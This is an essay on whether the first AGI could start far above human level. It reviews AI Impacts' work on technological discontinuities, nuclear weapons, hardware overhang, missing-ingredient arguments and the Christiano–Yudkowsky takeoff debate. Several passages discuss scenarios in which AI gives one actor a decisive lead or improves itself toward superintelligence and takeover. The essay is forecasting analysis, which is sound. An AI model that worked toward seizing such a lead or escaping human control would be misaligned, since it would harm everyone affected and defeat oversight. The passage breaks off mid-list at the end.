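# The "starting high" argument that the first AGI may arrive far above human level

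## What "starting high" means and why AI Impacts doubted it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Writers on AI risk call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". Takeoff may be fast or slow and, separately, continuous or discontinuous. The "starting high" argument is about where takeoff would begin. The argument is that a new kind of technology can score high on important measures when it first appears, so the first AGI might be very powerful as soon as it works, with no weak or merely human-level version before it.

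The name "starting high" comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review published in February 2018 by the research group AI Impacts. The review sets out eleven arguments for expecting a sudden jump in progress around AGI, including this one, with objections to each. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but called the question open. Katja Grace (2018) explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she had started collecting the arguments because the debate seemed to change nobody's mind. Many people who had thought about the subject still gave a sudden takeoff substantial probability, which suggested to her that she was "probably missing things".

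A jump at arrival would give people less warning, since they would have had no weaker AGI to study and make mistakes with. It could also give one company or government a decisive lead, which AI Impacts thought arguably requires a large jump somewhere on the path to AGI. Grace thought someone could take over the world without such a jump, but considered it less likely. A big lead also doesn't guarantee that whoever holds it will take over the world. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts point out that the United States once had a nuclear monopoly and did not use it to conquer the world.

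### How to size a jump

AI Impacts speaks of a discontinuity when an advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size comes in years: how long would the old trend have needed to deliver the same gain? If a measure rises 2 points a year and then gains 20 points at a stroke, that is ten years of progress at once. Where time has passed since the previous record, the researchers subtract it:

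size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at that rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up does not count as a jump.

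If a measure has always been at zero, the past gain per year is zero, so the formula counts any gain as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one, which was more progress than in all of previous history. This happens once for every measure that begins at zero, and AI Impacts treats such events separately. Its low base rate (how often something has happened across all comparable technologies) therefore covers only measures that were already changing. For those measures, the 2018 page describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare, with "around five" verified cases.

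The "starting high" argument is about how capable the first AGI is, not how fast AI improves afterwards. A modest first AGI that soon became a superintelligence would not be evidence for it. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each improved system does this work faster, so ability climbs steeply. AI Impacts treats that as a different argument and notes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same distinction. An AI that exceeds humans in every relevant skill could improve itself quickly, but this doesn't explain how the world gets to that point. If somewhat weaker systems can already speed up research somewhat, progress accelerates early and without a break. A jump requires something more, such as a threshold below which self-improvement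 stalls.

### The argument

The argument rests on a gap in AI Impacts' own count, which left out the first steps on new measures. The first roller coaster, for example, took the number of roller coasters from zero to one, which is of no interest, but it also started a second measure, the most joy that any roller coaster had caused. A new technology can therefore start measures more interesting than the number of copies that exist. Because the count excluded all of these first steps, its low base rate is no guide to how large they tend to be. Their size can't be measured in years of past progress either, since a new measure has none, so AI Impacts instead calls a starting value "high" when it already has a large social impact.

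Some traits do start high in an everyday sense. The first plane did not go very far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide. Its builders did not start with flying machines slightly larger than an albatross and work up to that width. A plane's width matters little to people's lives, but a proponent will say that if unimportant traits can start high, nothing obvious prevents important ones from doing so.

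That much would apply to any invention. AI Impacts lists three reasons why AGI in particular might start high:

1. AGI would be the first member of an especially novel class, so it is likelier than most inventions to begin progress on measures that have seen none.
2. A fully developed AGI would far exceed present capabilities on many measures. If the mature form is unusually powerful, perhaps the most basic working form is too.
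3. AGI may not come in versions that work but work badly.

AI Impacts says it does not understand the basis for the claim about low-quality versions well enough to explain it. One guess it offers is that general intelligence may depend on so few ideas that anyone with a partial version will soon have a complete one. Another is that development may progress steadily through stages that are useless in themselves, as half a word processor is useless for writing a letter.

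The appeal to novelty depends heavily on how one describes AGI. Although it would be the first artificial general intelligence, it would also be the latest of many ways to get cognitive work done, such as clerks, calculators and search engines.

### AI Impacts' objections

The main objection builds on that second description. Suppose AGI suddenly had enough of some new trait to revolutionise the economy. Its owners could then turn resources into profit much better than before. People have been improving at that for a very long time, so even if the new trait has no past trend, profit per unit of resources does, and it would have to jump too. AI Impacts says it is no coincidence that the high starting points it can think of are unimportant, because important ones would have shown up in some older, more general metric.

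This is a strong reply to the claim that the base rate for jumps doesn't apply to important first steps. AGI could still start high, since jumps do occur, but they are rare, so a proponent needs a specific reason to expect one from AGI. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it might not have looked properly at very broad metrics when unusual new technologies arrived.

The argument infers that a technology that is powerful when mature will also be powerful in its first form. AI Impacts replied that it knew of no such trend, though it had not searched for one. Of the jumps of more than ten years' progress that it had documented by then, only nuclear weapons seemed arguably very important. The others included high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

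Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) later supplied evidence that also counts against starting high. After several years of research on past technologies for AI Impacts, he reported that the first version of a major new capability is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first laser made a spot too faint to photograph for publication, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. All of these technologies became enormously valuable. His explanation is that people trying to reach a milestone first sacrifice everything else for it, as the crew of the first non-stop transatlantic flight did with a bomber modified for range. He offers this as an impression with examples, and his sample began as candidates for sudden jumps. He also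 gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. Even so, this is the most direct evidence available on how first versions perform.

AI Impacts' remaining objection is that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people are working examples of lesser general intelligence, so a weak but functional AGI must be possible. Humans also didn't go far beyond human level soon after reaching it, although the usual explanation is the brain's limited hardware, a limit computers need not share. The objection works against the view that general intelligence is all or nothing. It is much weaker as a forecast of what engineers will build first, since the first plane was 40 feet wide even though albatrosses had shown that smaller things could fly.

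AI Impacts concluded that no technology was likely to start high on any interesting measure, and that AGI did not seem especially likely to. It named three findings that would make the argument more compelling:

- a demonstration that it was confused about the broader metric, for instance a technology that started high on an interesting measure without moving any older one;
- historical data in which ultimately valuable technologies tended to start high or to produce discontinuities;
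- further arguments that AGI in particular would start high.

### Nuclear weapons as a test

The atomic bomb is a natural test of the broader-metric objection. The standard technical measure for explosives is relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT needed to match a given mass of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that relative effectiveness rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons had a value of around 4,500. The earlier trend was one doubling every five centuries, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, so on these round numbers the jump equals more than five thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates about seven thousand years.

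Nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar only slightly, if at all. An early bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and yielded the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to roughly $16,800 a ton. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton at 1920 prices, also in 2014 dollars. Adding development costs, spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946, raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 a ton. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material while the nuclear ones cover much more.

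This seems at first to support AI Impacts, whose 2018 review gives a theoretical reason to expect it. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed a certain speed, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the cost would cancel most of the gain. The first version of a technology can therefore perform far better than its predecessors while offering only slightly better value for money.

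But the bomb mattered enormously from the start. If a technology can matter that much while the broader metric stays flat, then importance does not imply a jump in a broader metric, and the bomb is the counterexample AI Impacts asked for. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that explosive energy per dollar was the wrong metric. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, partly concedes this. One plane could carry a nuclear weapon, whereas the same destruction by small bombs took many planes and crews, which appear to have cost much more than the bombs. The full cost of deploying the weapons may well have improved more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. She also mentions destruction per dollar and the effect on the chance of winning the war as measures closer to what people cared about, but AI Impacts did not try to estimate either.

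The escape probably works, but it keeps the link between importance and broader metrics only by granting that a broader metric did jump. That makes the bomb an example of a first version that arrived with great social impact. It also shows how much depends on the choice of metric. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, one commenter complains that enough archival digging and hindsight can make anything look continuous, and would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for the other large groups that had to react to them. The bomb was a jump by that test, regardless of its cost per ton.

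The atomic bomb is useful for forecasting AGI only if whatever made the first version so effective also applies to AGI, and there are several possible explanations. Korzekwa, who calls the bomb the clearest exception to his rule that first versions are terrible, credits wartime pressure. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* instead emphasises that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as anyone realised it was feasible, which suggests that the project was already worth its cost by the time of the discovery.

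A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggests that how good a first version is depends on whether theory came before practice. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of such engines, and early engines were very inefficient. The designers of the atomic bomb had the theory first and so, the commenter says, came close to the physical optimum on the first try. Korzekwa's figures make that last step doubtful. By 1960 there were devices with a thousand times the energy density of the first bomb, so a first version can start high and still be far from the physical optimum.

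The crash programme is the easiest of these causes to imagine for AGI. Korzekwa allows that a multi-billion-dollar state effort could produce a first version of some AI capability that is advanced enough to be a major global risk.

### The later historical study

AI Impacts' 2018 figure of "around five" cases came from an unfinished investigation. The finished version, which Grace summarised in April 2020, is much larger and uses different categories, so its counts are not an update of the earlier one. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of sudden progress through questions on social media, a bounty and their own searches, then pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. The project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs.

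In those trends, 63 events caused jumps of at least ten years. Ten of these jumps were both large (at least a hundred years) and robust (a clear departure from a well-formed trend). About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, that percentage is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Grace nonetheless concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This slightly weakens the broader-metric objection, which depends on jumps in established measures being rare.

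The distribution of the jumps restores some of that force. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Things people care about more directly, such as deaths from syphilis or the cost of explosives, changed more smoothly, though the study had few measures of that kind.

None of the ten large events could be a new technology starting high in the strict sense, because the method excluded every data point with fewer than two earlier ones, so it could not count a measure's first rise above zero. The study could detect a new kind of technology entering an existing measure far above the trend, and Grace listed how often this happens as a question for future work.

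Few of her ten cases qualify. The Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, were outsized examples of familiar things. The record-breaking superconductor of 1987 followed a related material, found the year before, that had been only 26 years ahead of the trend. Earlier technologies also count against treating the two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile as new technologies that started high, though these cases look more plausible at first.

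Transatlantic flight brought a real jump in speed, but anyone following the range of aircraft could have seen it coming. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners. Instead, planes improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, because they couldn't fly far enough. When their range finally sufficed, in 1919, the crossing became about four times faster all at once. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, also had a predecessor, in telegraphs on land. It started high only in that it was faster than a ship for messages of up to about 1,400 words. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, and it stopped working within about a month.

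That leaves nuclear weapons as the only clear case among the ten of a new technology whose first version was already formidable. One case, from a sample chosen because it contained jumps, is weak evidence for a general tendency, but it shows that a technology can start high.

Sempere's post estimates a base rate differently, using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had seen a big discontinuity. One of the 12, the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA), is closer to starting high than most of AI Impacts' cases, because he counts its invention as the discontinuity. His judgments rest on quick reading and use looser criteria than AI Impacts did. His 24% also covers the whole history of each technology. Another commenter on the *Conversation* objects that the initial estimate for a jump at the particular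 moment when AI becomes AGI should be much lower.

### What the argument leaves out

AI Impacts' section on starting high refers to important measures in general. It does not mention hardware overhang, where enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone first writes the software for them, and it does not claim that the first AGI would outclass people at everything. An AGI no cleverer than a competent office worker could start high on profit per dollar because it was cheap and worked around the clock.

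The claim that the first AGI will be far above human level is stronger and needs a further reason, for which there are three main candidates. Spare hardware might let the first AGI run faster or on a larger scale than human level requires. Adding one last missing ingredient might turn a poor system into a very good one. Finally, machine skills are uneven, so by the time a system matches people at the tasks they do best, it may have long surpassed them at the rest.

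## Whether spare computing hardware could put the first AGI above human level

Spare hardware can lift the first AGI above human level only if computers stop holding AI back well before AGI arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a forecast that several AI researchers and commentators had made. Computers as powerful as the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, and once they are, somebody will write human-level software within another two decades, so human-level AI will arrive before 2060. ("Singularity" is an older word for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring.)

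Critics usually dispute that cheap computers lead to good software, since people can have fast machines without knowing how to program them. Sandberg (2010) partly sympathizes in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of the joint talk. He notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. AI may depend on rare insights that have to come one after another, he suggests, and ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people do in ten.

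The two authors then asked how much hardware would be left over when the software first worked. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build AGI as soon as the largest machine they can afford can run it, and the AGI takes up nearly all of that machine. This leaves little room for extra copies, and any intelligence explosion can go no faster than the supply of new hardware allows.

If software is the bottleneck, computers become powerful enough to run a human-level AGI before researchers know how to build one, and they keep improving during the search. By the time researchers find the last idea they need, the available hardware far exceeds what one human-level system requires. The developers can immediately run many copies of the AGI, or a faster or larger version. This surplus is larger the longer the search takes.

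Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AGI should arrive more suddenly if it arrives late than if it arrives early. People who are optimistic about software should expect AGI early, with growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while pessimists should expect it late and very suddenly. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival. He considered a late, sudden arrival dangerous because years of disappointing results would have left most societies unprepared.

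### What a surplus would buy

Suppose, for example, that hardware doubles in power every two years, and that the software arrives ten years after an affordable machine could have run one human-level system. Power would have doubled five times by then, so the developers would have 32 times the computing power needed to run one such system.

Developers with 32 times the computing power that a human-level system needs could run 32 copies of it, which would amount to a small firm of human-level workers. If the work can be sped up that way, they could instead run one system 32 times faster, so that it did a year's thinking in about eleven days. Salamon (2011) was describing this use when she wrote that the first AIs might run much faster than humans if software is the limit. Or the developers could build a system 32 times larger. Only this last option could raise the quality of thought. Copies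 and speed let developers get more human-level thinking done by a deadline, which may be very valuable, but they don't produce ideas that a person with enough time could never have had.

The larger system might not count as starting high, because it might not be the first AGI. If researchers test new ideas on small machines, the first AGI will be roughly human-level and the larger system will follow as part of takeoff. If they test each idea on their largest machine, the first AGI may already be far larger than human-level performance requires, and so skip human level. Developers of a system that learns also need enough spare hardware to train it at the larger size, not only to run it.

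Nick Bostrom made a parallel point about text in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a session of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom suggests that a smart AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much better as a result. This is a content overhang, because humanity has already written the material and a machine that suddenly became able to read well could use all of it.

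### Whether the surplus would still be there

A participant in the same 2014 discussion asked why anyone would have a human-level AI that could read very fast but hadn't yet read most of the internet. Its developers would have used that text earlier, to make a stupid system slightly less stupid. The participant said the same of hardware. If it is cheap, useful and can partly replace good software, a project will be using a lot of it long before human level. Using either resource doesn't seem to require human-level intelligence, so it would be surprising if either were still unused by then.

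This reply has held up well for text. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn to read by training on a large part of the public internet, so they have used most of the available text before they reach human level.

*Superintelligence 27*, a later session of the group, summarises another of Bostrom's points that supports the reply in the case of hardware. More hardware makes brute-force methods workable, so developers need to understand less. A growing surplus therefore makes it more likely that somebody will build AGI by crude means and end the wait for AGI. The late, sharp arrival that Shulman and Sandberg describe requires a software problem that extra hardware does little to solve.

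AI Impacts gives much the same answer to an argument from brain size. Humans have bigger brains than their hominid relatives and achieve vastly more, and among people brain size appears to correlate with intelligence. If size explains the difference, more hardware should make an AI disproportionately better. AI Impacts replies that if hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it at any given level of ability. There would be a jump only if the opportunity to benefit from more hardware appeared suddenly. AI Impacts also doubts that brain size explains the difference, since evolution wasn't selecting for skills such as theoretical physics, and humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge.

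Copying is a harder case, because nobody can copy an AGI before one exists. AI Impacts points out that almost every product costs a great deal to develop and much less to reproduce, and that this rarely causes a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Similarly, the first AGI would replace slightly worse AI on the machines it was copied to. Copying might amplify a jump with another cause, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could start one.

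In a more specific version of the copying argument, developers need computing power to search for a design that works, to train a system of that design, and to run the trained system. If searching takes much more computing power than training, and training much more than running, then anyone with enough for the search can run a vast number of copies as soon as training ends. AI Impacts gives the same reply as before, but finds it more plausible here that it has missed a stronger form of the argument.

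These replies assume that a slightly worse AI comes just before the first AGI, which proponents of starting high deny. The 2014 discussion includes this rejoinder too. Perhaps sub-human systems can't read at all, or perhaps the right algorithm has so little in common with earlier ones that it fails completely until it works. Earlier software then couldn't have used up the spare hardware, and a single insight would make all of it usable at once.

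The commenter who offered this rejoinder also saw that it requires the proponent to explain why the insight would be so sudden. Spare hardware can't be the explanation. Bostrom's suggestion that one last key insight might come when everything else is ready would explain the suddenness, but it needs its own support. Without that support, the spare hardware affects only how big a jump would be and gives no reason to expect one.

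### Chess and other technologies

Chess programs can be used to measure how much more an old computer could do with better software. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated ten thousand matches in which Stockfish 8, a strong conventional program, played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. He then matched the slower speeds to actual computers. Stockfish 8 would have reached world champion Garry Kasparov's rating on a desktop computer with a 1994 processor. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. At its largest, the overhang was a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

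That surplus is bigger than the 32-fold one in the example, but the people who owned those computers in 1994 got no benefit from it. Programmers took more than two decades to write the software, improving it gradually. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke's 2021 follow-up, found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, which is about eight years newer. The software gain was therefore as large as the whole surplus in the example, but it was spread over eight years and many releases. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period, which accounts for 30–50% of the improvement in play.

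Chess programs also passed through the human range slowly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman play at about 49 years. So an overhang that is obvious in hindsight can exist without a sudden rise in ability.

Hippke's figures may not carry over to AGI. The gap shrank on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much, and he tested the two Stockfish versions only in fast games. A program based on a neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, was less suited to old hardware than Stockfish. He adds that if AGI depends on specialised chips, the world's older computers will be of little use to it.

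The broadest search of other technologies is AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from December 2023. The researcher looked through several hundred graphs for cases where an outside event halted a technology while an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which did not rise significantly between 1939 and 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, though not quite to its old trend. AI Impacts suggests that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car sooner.

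This search was about what would follow a temporary ban on AI development. It excluded delays caused by technical difficulty, which are the kind Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. One excluded case, optical cables, fits their argument much better. Progress stalled because the move from the third generation to the fourth required three changes at once. Once engineers had made all three, performance climbed rapidly back to the earlier trend.

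AI Impacts does not count a return to trend after a stall as a jump, but such a return could still be enough for the first AGI to start above human level. Optical cables are therefore a precedent for this mechanism, but the only one among hundreds of graphs.

### Hardware and software in 2026

AI companies' spending suggests that they are not in the software-limited position, in which they would have much more computing power than they could use. One estimate, in the discussion of a post that the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen wrote after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, is that the hardware devoted to large language models was growing about fourfold a year, counting both bigger budgets and better chips. If chips double in power every two years, they improve about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth would come from buying more of them. Companies with a large idle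 surplus would have little reason to do this. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* likewise describes better AI as requiring exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, with bottlenecks likely around 2030.

Software is also improving quickly. According to the same discussion, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by an estimated factor of three to four each year. The discussion also includes a guess that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly, so hardware is a serious constraint on research but far from the only one.

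At those rates, an algorithm that suddenly made existing hardware 32 times as effective would deliver about three years of software progress at once. A ten-year jump, the size AI Impacts looked for in its historical work, would require a gain of at least 59,000 times. But even three years of progress at the current pace, arriving all at once, could take a system from just below human level to well above it.

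Developers could also buy more chips after a breakthrough. At the time of the discussion, AI accounted for around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Converting all the rest to AI would have multiplied the supply of new AI chips by less than seven, and the possible increase shrinks as AI's share grows.

Surplus copies are much easier to get, even when hardware is the bottleneck. Shulman and Sandberg expected a hardware-limited AGI to fill the machine it ran on, but with neural networks, training is what fills the machine. Hippke notes that creating a network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it. By a common rule of thumb, handling a token (a word or part of a word) takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same machines could then generate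 300 billion tokens a day. If each AI worker uses a million tokens a day, the company could run 300,000 of them. The real number could be much lower, because machines generate text less efficiently than they train on it and hard problems can take far more tokens.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a higher number, hundreds of millions of AGIs, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. AI Impacts' point about audio players applies whatever the number, because companies already run earlier models on the same chips. The new workforce would therefore replace one that was only somewhat less able, unless the new model was much more capable than the earlier ones.

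AI in 2026 looks limited more by hardware than by software, so the first AGI would probably start with many copies but little spare computing capacity for making it smarter. This judgement assumes that AGI will grow out of today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes rejects a smooth path from those models to superintelligence and expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI. If he is right and that kind needs much less computing power, the data centres that companies are now building for language models would be the overhang.

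## Whether one late missing ingredient could do it

If one last key insight comes when everything else is ready, as Bostrom suggested, the final stretch of progress could be very easy. That would explain a sudden jump, which spare hardware alone cannot do. The suggestion fits a rough formula of his, which Steven Byrnes uses in *Foom & Doom 1*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

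Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. If only one idea is missing, recalcitrance drops as soon as somebody finds it, and AI's ability can rise sharply without extra effort. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* compares this to a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is added. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which a single insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence. AI would then go directly from far below human level to human level or beyond.

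### An illustrative model

Suppose, for illustration, that a system's performance is the product of ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Nine parts score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.01, so the product is about 0.004. Improving the tenth part to 0.9 raises the product to about 0.35, a 90-fold jump from one improvement. But if developers had already found a workaround that brought the weak part to 0.3, performance would have been about 0.12 beforehand, and the final improvement would only triple it.

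Several missing ingredients would have much the same effect as one, because only the last fix would look like a breakthrough. If two parts are at 0.01, overall performance, which is the product of all the parts, is about 0.00004. Fixing the first of the two multiplies performance by 90, but the result is only 0.004, which is still useless.

The model also shows why developers would look for workarounds. Improving the weak part from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles performance, while perfecting any one of the other nine adds only 11%. Anyone who knows which part is weak will therefore work on it. A big final jump requires a weak part that nobody has identified, or one that stays useless until it is nearly complete.

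Even a 90-fold jump might not take a system above human level. If human performance is 0.3 in this model, the new system barely passes it, and if it is 0.1, the new system is far ahead. The missing ingredient determines how sudden the change is, but the level the system reaches depends on how good the other nine parts already were.

### Whether intelligence is one simple idea

AI Impacts discusses a version of the claim under the name "one algorithm". People tend to discover simple technologies in a few steps, perhaps in one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. Intelligence might be simple, since evolution found it relatively quickly, and some people think that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go are most of what other intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the one algorithm. In that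 case no insight is missing, and the remaining progress depends mostly on hardware.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. Simple inventions may cause jumps more often than complicated ones, but the chance that any one will cause a jump still seems low. Someone who thinks intelligence is simpler than everything invented so far needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knew of none. It would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and simple inventions also turned out to have caused jumps that its historical research missed.

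A simple idea can also take a long time to work well. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in a reply under *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to get from the core idea to today's systems. A short description of a finished system is therefore little guide to how many poor versions came before it.

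AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a popular example on the other side. It taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its designers had rebuilt an earlier program's design rather than just training that program for longer, and the new system learned much faster. Such a jump can happen even if each system improves smoothly during its own training, because the break comes when developers switch designs.

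AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a jump, at least in playing several games with one system, but had not investigated whether anyone had been trying hard to do that before. It also noted that one case among many lines of AI research would not much raise the odds of a jump elsewhere. AlphaZero is also a weak precedent for starting high because its steep curve did not take machines from feeble to superhuman play. Programs had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go.

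### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

The standard reply to the missing-ingredient argument is that someone will build a cruder version before anyone has the full one. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to work out how to do it well. He therefore expected a slightly less intelligent AI to come before an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the later one. He also did not think that a late missing ingredient, or "secret sauce", was common in the history of technology. He considered AI applications the closest analogy to AGI, and these had so far depended relatively little on key insights.

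Christiano applied the same reasoning to universality, a system's capacity to keep learning on its own until it can do almost anything. If universality is very useful, designers will sacrifice speed or accept higher costs to get it early, so the first universal systems should be weak. But he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

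When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would matter much. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that one with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons sets off the next, and the reaction dies out if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last but grows if it is 1.001 times as large.

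Yudkowsky's favourite example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, he says, but far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replied that this difference does not matter here. A small evolutionary change turned a brain that worked for chimpanzee tasks into one that could eventually handle nuclear physics, he argued, so there must be designs that a small change can make far more capable.

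This is good evidence that a small change can unlock many abilities at once, but weaker evidence that engineers will make that change only after everything else is in place. Engineers can also compensate for a poor design by running it on a machine a thousand times larger, which evolution largely could not do.

His commercial examples have a similar gap. He asks where to find an earlier cryptocurrency that had almost all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before it and handled a tenth as many transactions. There was none, but Bitcoin had hardly any users in its first year. The idea arrived abruptly, and its impact built up over a decade. For the example to support an argument about the first AGI, the idea and its impact would have to arrive together.

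Yudkowsky also concedes that it is "very plausibly true" that AI will first become universal in a form weaker than humans. This matters more for starting high than for his wider argument. He disputes that years must then pass before anything much stronger appears. The early system might already write code and do exact arithmetic, which early humans could not do, and its developers could quickly give it a hundred times more computing power. The first AGI would start high only if they added that power in a single step.

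Gradualists also object that expecting both the sudden discovery of a missing ingredient and an intelligence explosion seems to require two extraordinary events at almost the same time. Proponents answer that there is only one event, because a system able to reason about the physical world in general can also do AI research. On their view, the impact of an invention's first version depends on what the invention can do, so the first AGI would have a far larger impact than the first word processor did.

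That answer explains why an explosion might follow soon after AGI, but not why a new ingredient should turn up just as larger versions of existing systems approach human level. Anyone who expects those systems to reach human level anyway has to treat the timing as a coincidence. The comparison with word processors also assumes that the first AGI works about as well as a mature one, and Korzekwa's history of terrible first versions suggests that it won't.

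### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, avoids that coincidence by arguing that current systems won't reach AGI. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge, but he is unsure how they would get far beyond it. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, close to the one in the human brain.

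Byrnes's evidence that a very powerful learning algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same structure. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people have used it without modification to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that the algorithm has yet to be found.

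Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of this kind from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10²². A commenter on his post estimates that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford one.

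Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to need only 0–30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research covering the same distance. Byrnes's main reason for the difference is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. He adds two further considerations:

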